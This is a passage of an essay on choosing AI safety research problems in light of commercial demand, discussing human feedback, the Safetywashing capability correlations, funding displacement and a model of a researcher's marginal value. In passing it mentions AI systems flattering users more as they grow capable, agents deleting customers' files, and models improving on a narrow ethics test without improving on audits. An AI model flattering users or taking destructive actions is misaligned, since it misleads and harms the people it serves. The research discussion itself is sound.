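Popular problems also come with computing power, contractors and colleagues. Researchers studying side effects would have benefited from all three when they were still testing agents in gridworlds. But a company gives these resources mainly to its own employees, and an additional researcher usually contributes less where the resources are plentiful.

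Adoption is a better reason to follow demand, because a safety method can prevent accidents only if people use it. People in the field call safety work an "alignment windfall", the opposite of an "alignment tax", if a company expects it to help align very powerful future AI and to pay for itself within about a year. The standard example is human feedback. Jan Leike, who took over the human feedback team at OpenAI in 2021, estimated that human feedback accounted for 5 to 20 per cent of the total cost of the version of GPT-3 trained this way, including staff and contractors.

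Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, divides research tasks into small steps that people can check. It describes this method as a windfall, because it is both safe and profitable. Customers' reputations depend on Elicit's answers, so they buy the product mainly for its reliability. Companies can only adopt methods they know about, and startups seldom plan more than a month or two ahead. An outsider may therefore speed up the adoption of a safe and profitable method by finding it early and publishing it.

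However, companies can abandon a method when it no longer helps their business. OpenAI dropped its extra cautious instructions for Codex when it wanted the agent to work more independently. Some safety problems may never produce a windfall, and people who distinguish windfalls from taxes tend to class safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift as taxes. Companies founded to work on safety face commercial pressure too. In the discussion of *There should be more alignment driven startups*, a supporter of the idea conceded that such firms might choose work that appeals to investors over work that is most useful.

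### Christiano's defence of human feedback

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on human feedback. He had chosen it as a step toward more ambitious methods such as debate and amplification, which also train models on expensive human judgements, and not because it would sell. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it. He argued that it is hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solutions.

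The main objection is that human feedback made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A critic replied that ChatGPT, then two months old, had started a race between Microsoft and Google and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success.

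Christiano thought the convenient chat window and the underlying model mattered more than reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that training on good example conversations would have worked almost as well. He estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are guesses that depend on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without human feedback training.

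Christiano also expected that someone else would have developed the method eventually. This reduces both his responsibility for speeding up AI and his credit for making it safer. His remaining contribution is that the method arrived earlier, and the value of that depends on what researchers did with the extra time.

On that point, Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. The objection he found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. His defence therefore supports following demand when a commercial method is a step towards a harder problem that researchers are ready to tackle. It gives much less support to improving the method for its own sake, and he didn't count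 every improvement to human feedback as progress on alignment.

### When outside work replaces company work

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that governments and charitable foundations add little when they fund alignment work that mainly makes AI more useful. Companies already have strong reasons to do that work, and government or foundation money might replace theirs.

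A profit-seeking company should keep adding people to a safety problem until one more person would earn it more on another project. Suppose a company reaches that point with ten people working on prompt injection. If a foundation then pays three outsiders to publish defences that replace the work of three employees, the company can move those employees to new features. Customers would be no safer, and the foundation would in effect have paid for product development.

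Outside work rarely replaces a company's own work this completely. Outsiders may find something the company's staff would have missed, or make a safeguard cheap enough to run that companies use it more. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, for example, became much more practical once they needed less computing. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends this kind of work because developers of later systems will weigh each safety feature's drawbacks against its benefits.

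Some people go further and argue that preventing visible accidents can be useless or even harmful, because accidents prompt companies and governments to act. The attack on Hugging Face did increase companies' interest in security. But this is a weak reason to leave known faults alone, because accidents harm people even when they lead to improvements, and nobody can be sure that the next one will be small or that governments will respond well.

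A better-supported worry is what Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 million, and an accident would cost the company $50 million and outsiders $150 million. The company gains on average if the chance of an accident is below 20 per cent. If the company's earnings are the only benefit, society gains on average only if the chance is below 5 per cent.

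Research that lowers the risk from 25 to 15 per cent would make the release profitable for the company, but the expected harm would still be $30 million, for a gain of $10 million. If further research lowered the risk to 4 per cent, the expected harm would fall to $8 million and the release would be worthwhile. The company has some reason to continue the research, because it bears a quarter of the harm, but it may stop too early. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block the release at 15 per cent.

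### Safety tests that better models pass anyway

Hendrycks and Mazeika also worry about safety research that makes AI more capable, because more capable systems can do more harm and more good. They give human feedback as an example, since users prefer smarter models. They want researchers to report how much a method improves both safety and general ability, and to look for methods that improve safety more than general ability.

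In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far models' safety scores rise with their general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and combined them into one capability score. For this they used the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.

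Next they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If four models have the same order on both lists except that the last two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80 per cent. A negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

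| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Understanding of long texts, used in scalable oversight experiments | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognition of unusual photographs | ImageNet-A | 98% |
| Resistance to images altered by an attacker | PGD | −42% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
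| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67% |

The two image tests used separate vision models, whose capability was measured by their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Scores on about half of all the safety tests rose closely with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could do well on these tests by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. They advised researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models improve.

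Under this advice, a problem that companies fund can still be worth choosing. Companies pay for defences against jailbreaks, but more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks in these tests. The 2026 results on prompt injection and destructive actions also show that more capable models aren't reliably safer. Flattery looks like a better problem for outsiders to work on than any of these, because it increased with capability and customers may not object to it.

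The correlations are an imperfect guide. Companies with the best models probably also spend the most on safety training, so a high correlation doesn't prove that capability alone improved the score. Ren and colleagues partly address this by testing models that had not yet had such training, and the correlation for MT-Bench was still 64 per cent. Their criticism of scalable oversight is less convincing. Researchers in that field use difficult questions to test how much a method helps a person get the truth from a system that knows more than they do, and a model's own score on those questions does not measure that.

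The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Suppose one weather model always gives a 90 per cent chance of rain and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another always gives 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches how often they are right. But the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, gives them 0.09 and 0.24, because it also rewards accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 per cent correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone. A researcher who wants to reduce overconfidence could therefore make progress that a better model would not have brought anyway, but only by measuring calibration error separately from accuracy.

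### Neglected harms and easy versions

Hendrycks and Mazeika list reasons why a problem might be neglected. It may involve values that markets ignore, such as equality, or harm spread over many people. It may concern rare disasters or the distant future, or need skills that few researchers have. Some problems are neglected because people don't consider them respectable. Several of these reasons would also keep customers from paying for a solution, so a researcher who follows demand will tend to miss such problems.

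Companies may also fund only part of a problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) observes that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but usually not robust enough for rare events outside past experience. Schulman and Steinhardt had also helped write the 2016 list. The paper's example of commercial pressure is Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX because it was trying to keep up with a competitor. Two crashes killed 346 people and badly hurt Boeing's customers, so a company may invest too little in safety even when failures harm its own customers, if those failures are rare and competition is strong.

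Researchers can choose an easy version of a problem even without commercial pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues criticised the focus on attacks that change an image only slightly, since someone trying to get past a filter for copyrighted pictures can rotate them instead. But companies have an extra reason to choose the easy version, because they can quickly improve a score on a familiar test and easily advertise it.

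In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic showed how misleading such a score can be. When they trained older Claude models on cases resembling a test of fictional ethical dilemmas, the models did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas carried over better, and reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though the training cases looked quite different. Anthropic looked for the more general remedy and published it, so a company may fund the difficult version of a problem as well. But if Anthropic had checked only the original test, the narrow training would have looked successful.

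### How much one more researcher adds

A simple calculation can combine importance, neglectedness and adoption. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers on a problem produces the same amount of progress. If the problem has importance $I$ and $N$ researchers, and companies adopt the results with probability $a$, one more researcher adds roughly

$$\frac{aI}{N}.$$

In an invented example, problem A is popular with companies and has 500 researchers and an importance of 10. Problem B is unpopular with companies and has 20 researchers and an importance of 4. Ignoring the chance of adoption, the value of another researcher is importance divided by the number of researchers, which is 10/500, or 0.02, for A and 4/20, or 0.2, for B. If companies adopt results on A 90 per cent of the time, the expected value for A is 0.018. B is then the better choice if its chance of adoption exceeds 0.018/0.2,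 or 9 per cent.

The low threshold makes neglected problems look very attractive, but it depends on returns diminishing quickly as more people join and on B being as tractable as A. If the value of another researcher fell with the square root of $N$ instead of with $N$, the threshold would be 45 per cent. If a researcher on B made only a tenth as much progress as one on A, the threshold under the original formula would be 90 per cent, and B would have an advantage only if companies were at least as likely to adopt its results as A's.

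A problem may have few researchers because others tried it and got stuck. Impact penalties for side effects, for example, had no good baseline, and 20 more researchers might not have found one. A small headcount is a reason to look at a problem, but a researcher should then find out why so few people work on it.

### What early work is worth if companies arrive later

Companies may also enter a neglected field, as they did with side effects once agents could delete customers' files. Suppose they put 180 researchers on B after two years. B then has 200 researchers, and one more adds 4/200, or 0.02, the same as one more would have added to A before adoption. Someone who joins B then has missed most of the advantage.

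The value of joining earlier depends on how much of the work the companies would have done anyway. If they would have repeated all of it, two years of one person's work saves a team of 200 about four days. Let $r$ be the share they would have repeated. Two years on B are then worth $2 \times 0.2 \times a(1-r)$, compared with $2 \times 0.018$ for two years on A, so B is better when

$$a(1-r) > 0.09.$$

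If the early results have an even chance of adoption, B is better as long as companies would have repeated fewer than 82 per cent of them. This calculation favours A because it leaves out the possibility that companies might have repeated A's work too. It also leaves out any good that the early results do during the two years.

In the history of the 2016 list, companies built products with the early work on human feedback, but OpenAI did not visibly use impact penalties when it needed to reduce side effects. The researchers who developed the penalties still left a clear account of what goes wrong, which may have spared others from repeating the attempt. These two cases are too few to estimate how likely companies are to adopt work on a safety problem.

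Early work on a safety problem stays useful for longer if money can't quickly replace it. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also quote the economist Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on the "ideas that are lying around". A company whose agent has just deleted customers' files will use a method that already works, because it can't wait for one that needs years of research.

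Commercial demand for multi-agent safety may still be low, as it was for work on side effects before 2025, because companies are only beginning to sell teams of agents. A tested method for identifying which agent caused an accident could be much more valuable if it is ready before customers start complaining.

### Researchers inside companies

If a researcher turns down a job at an AI company, the company will usually hire someone else. A researcher who takes the job therefore adds only what the replacement would not have done. On a commercially valuable problem, that often means working on a more general version than the product requires. For example, an employee working on OpenAI's test of destructive actions could propose adding files belonging to the user's colleagues, or a website the agent might overload. The company already has the staff and the simulator, so the extra cost would be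 modest, and any improvement could reach the product quickly.

A company employee can also keep measuring a fault after complaints stop and the company has less commercial reason to look for it. This takes some support from management, which may not last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. The institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. An employee whose project depends on such a commitment would be wise to find a commercial reason for the project too.

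### Academics

Academics can seldom compete with companies in studying the faults of the latest products, because they lack usage records and often the computing power. They have more freedom to work on general theory and on harms that nobody will pay to prevent. They can also study products from outside, as university researchers did in VERIHARM-BENCH.

Academics can be well suited to a problem that companies are already working on. Delaney and colleagues thought universities were particularly suited to interpretability, because it produces papers and does not require the largest models. But interpretability was also the second most common topic in their count of company research. An academic would therefore need an approach that companies are not already using, or a reason to check the companies' results independently.

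Companies' requests to outsiders can help academics choose a problem, because they show what a company finds useful but hasn't fully provided for itself. Anthropic's recommended research directions include better ways of measuring what AI can do, since models quickly reach the top of even very difficult tests while their practical effects often lag behind. Anthropic wants tests of weapons-related abilities to take place in secure laboratories with government involvement, but there are many other abilities to measure, such as doing original research. A good public test would also help people check a company's claims. However, a company is unlikely to ask for research that would embarrass it.

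### Governments and charitable funders

Funders have the strongest reason to avoid work that companies already pay for, because they can choose among whole fields and don't need to make a profit. Guest and colleagues advise funders to start with the projects that reduce large-scale risks the most relative to how much they increase usefulness. A funder with a large budget will run out of the best projects and then move on to ones with more commercial value.

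Delaney and colleagues add that funders should make different bets from companies, so that society does not depend on one approach. They also think funders should often accept a high chance of failure when success would matter a great deal. In a follow-up, *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest call on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps.

But a funder who relied on the 2024 forecasts could duplicate Anthropic's later work on misaligned models. Forecasts that companies will neglect a problem need regular checking, especially when products are changing quickly. Funders can also write grants that remain useful if companies start working on the same problem, for instance by paying for public tests and researcher training.

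The British government funds research on mathematical safety guarantees, a field that companies avoid. CFG's *We have no science of safe AI* argues more generally that governments must lead because industry is unlikely to make a science of safe AI a priority. It also describes companies' investment in comprehensive safety research as minimal. That description is too sweeping if it includes human feedback and jailbreak defences, but it fits mathematical guarantees and general theories of side effects much better.

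Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked for neglected work more systematically by commissioning a review from Michael Dickens. He examined 34 areas and identified 77 organisations working in them. One of the main findings was that too few people were doing policy advocacy and communication to get safety recommendations implemented, which matters because research reduces risk only if companies or governments act on it.

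This kind of funding lets a funder change commercial demand as well as follow or avoid it, which could change the result of the earlier calculation. If results on problem B have a 5 per cent chance of adoption, another researcher should choose A. If a new rule makes companies pay for the harm that B causes and raises the chance to 15 per cent, B becomes the better choice, and the work of the 20 people already working on it is worth three times as much.
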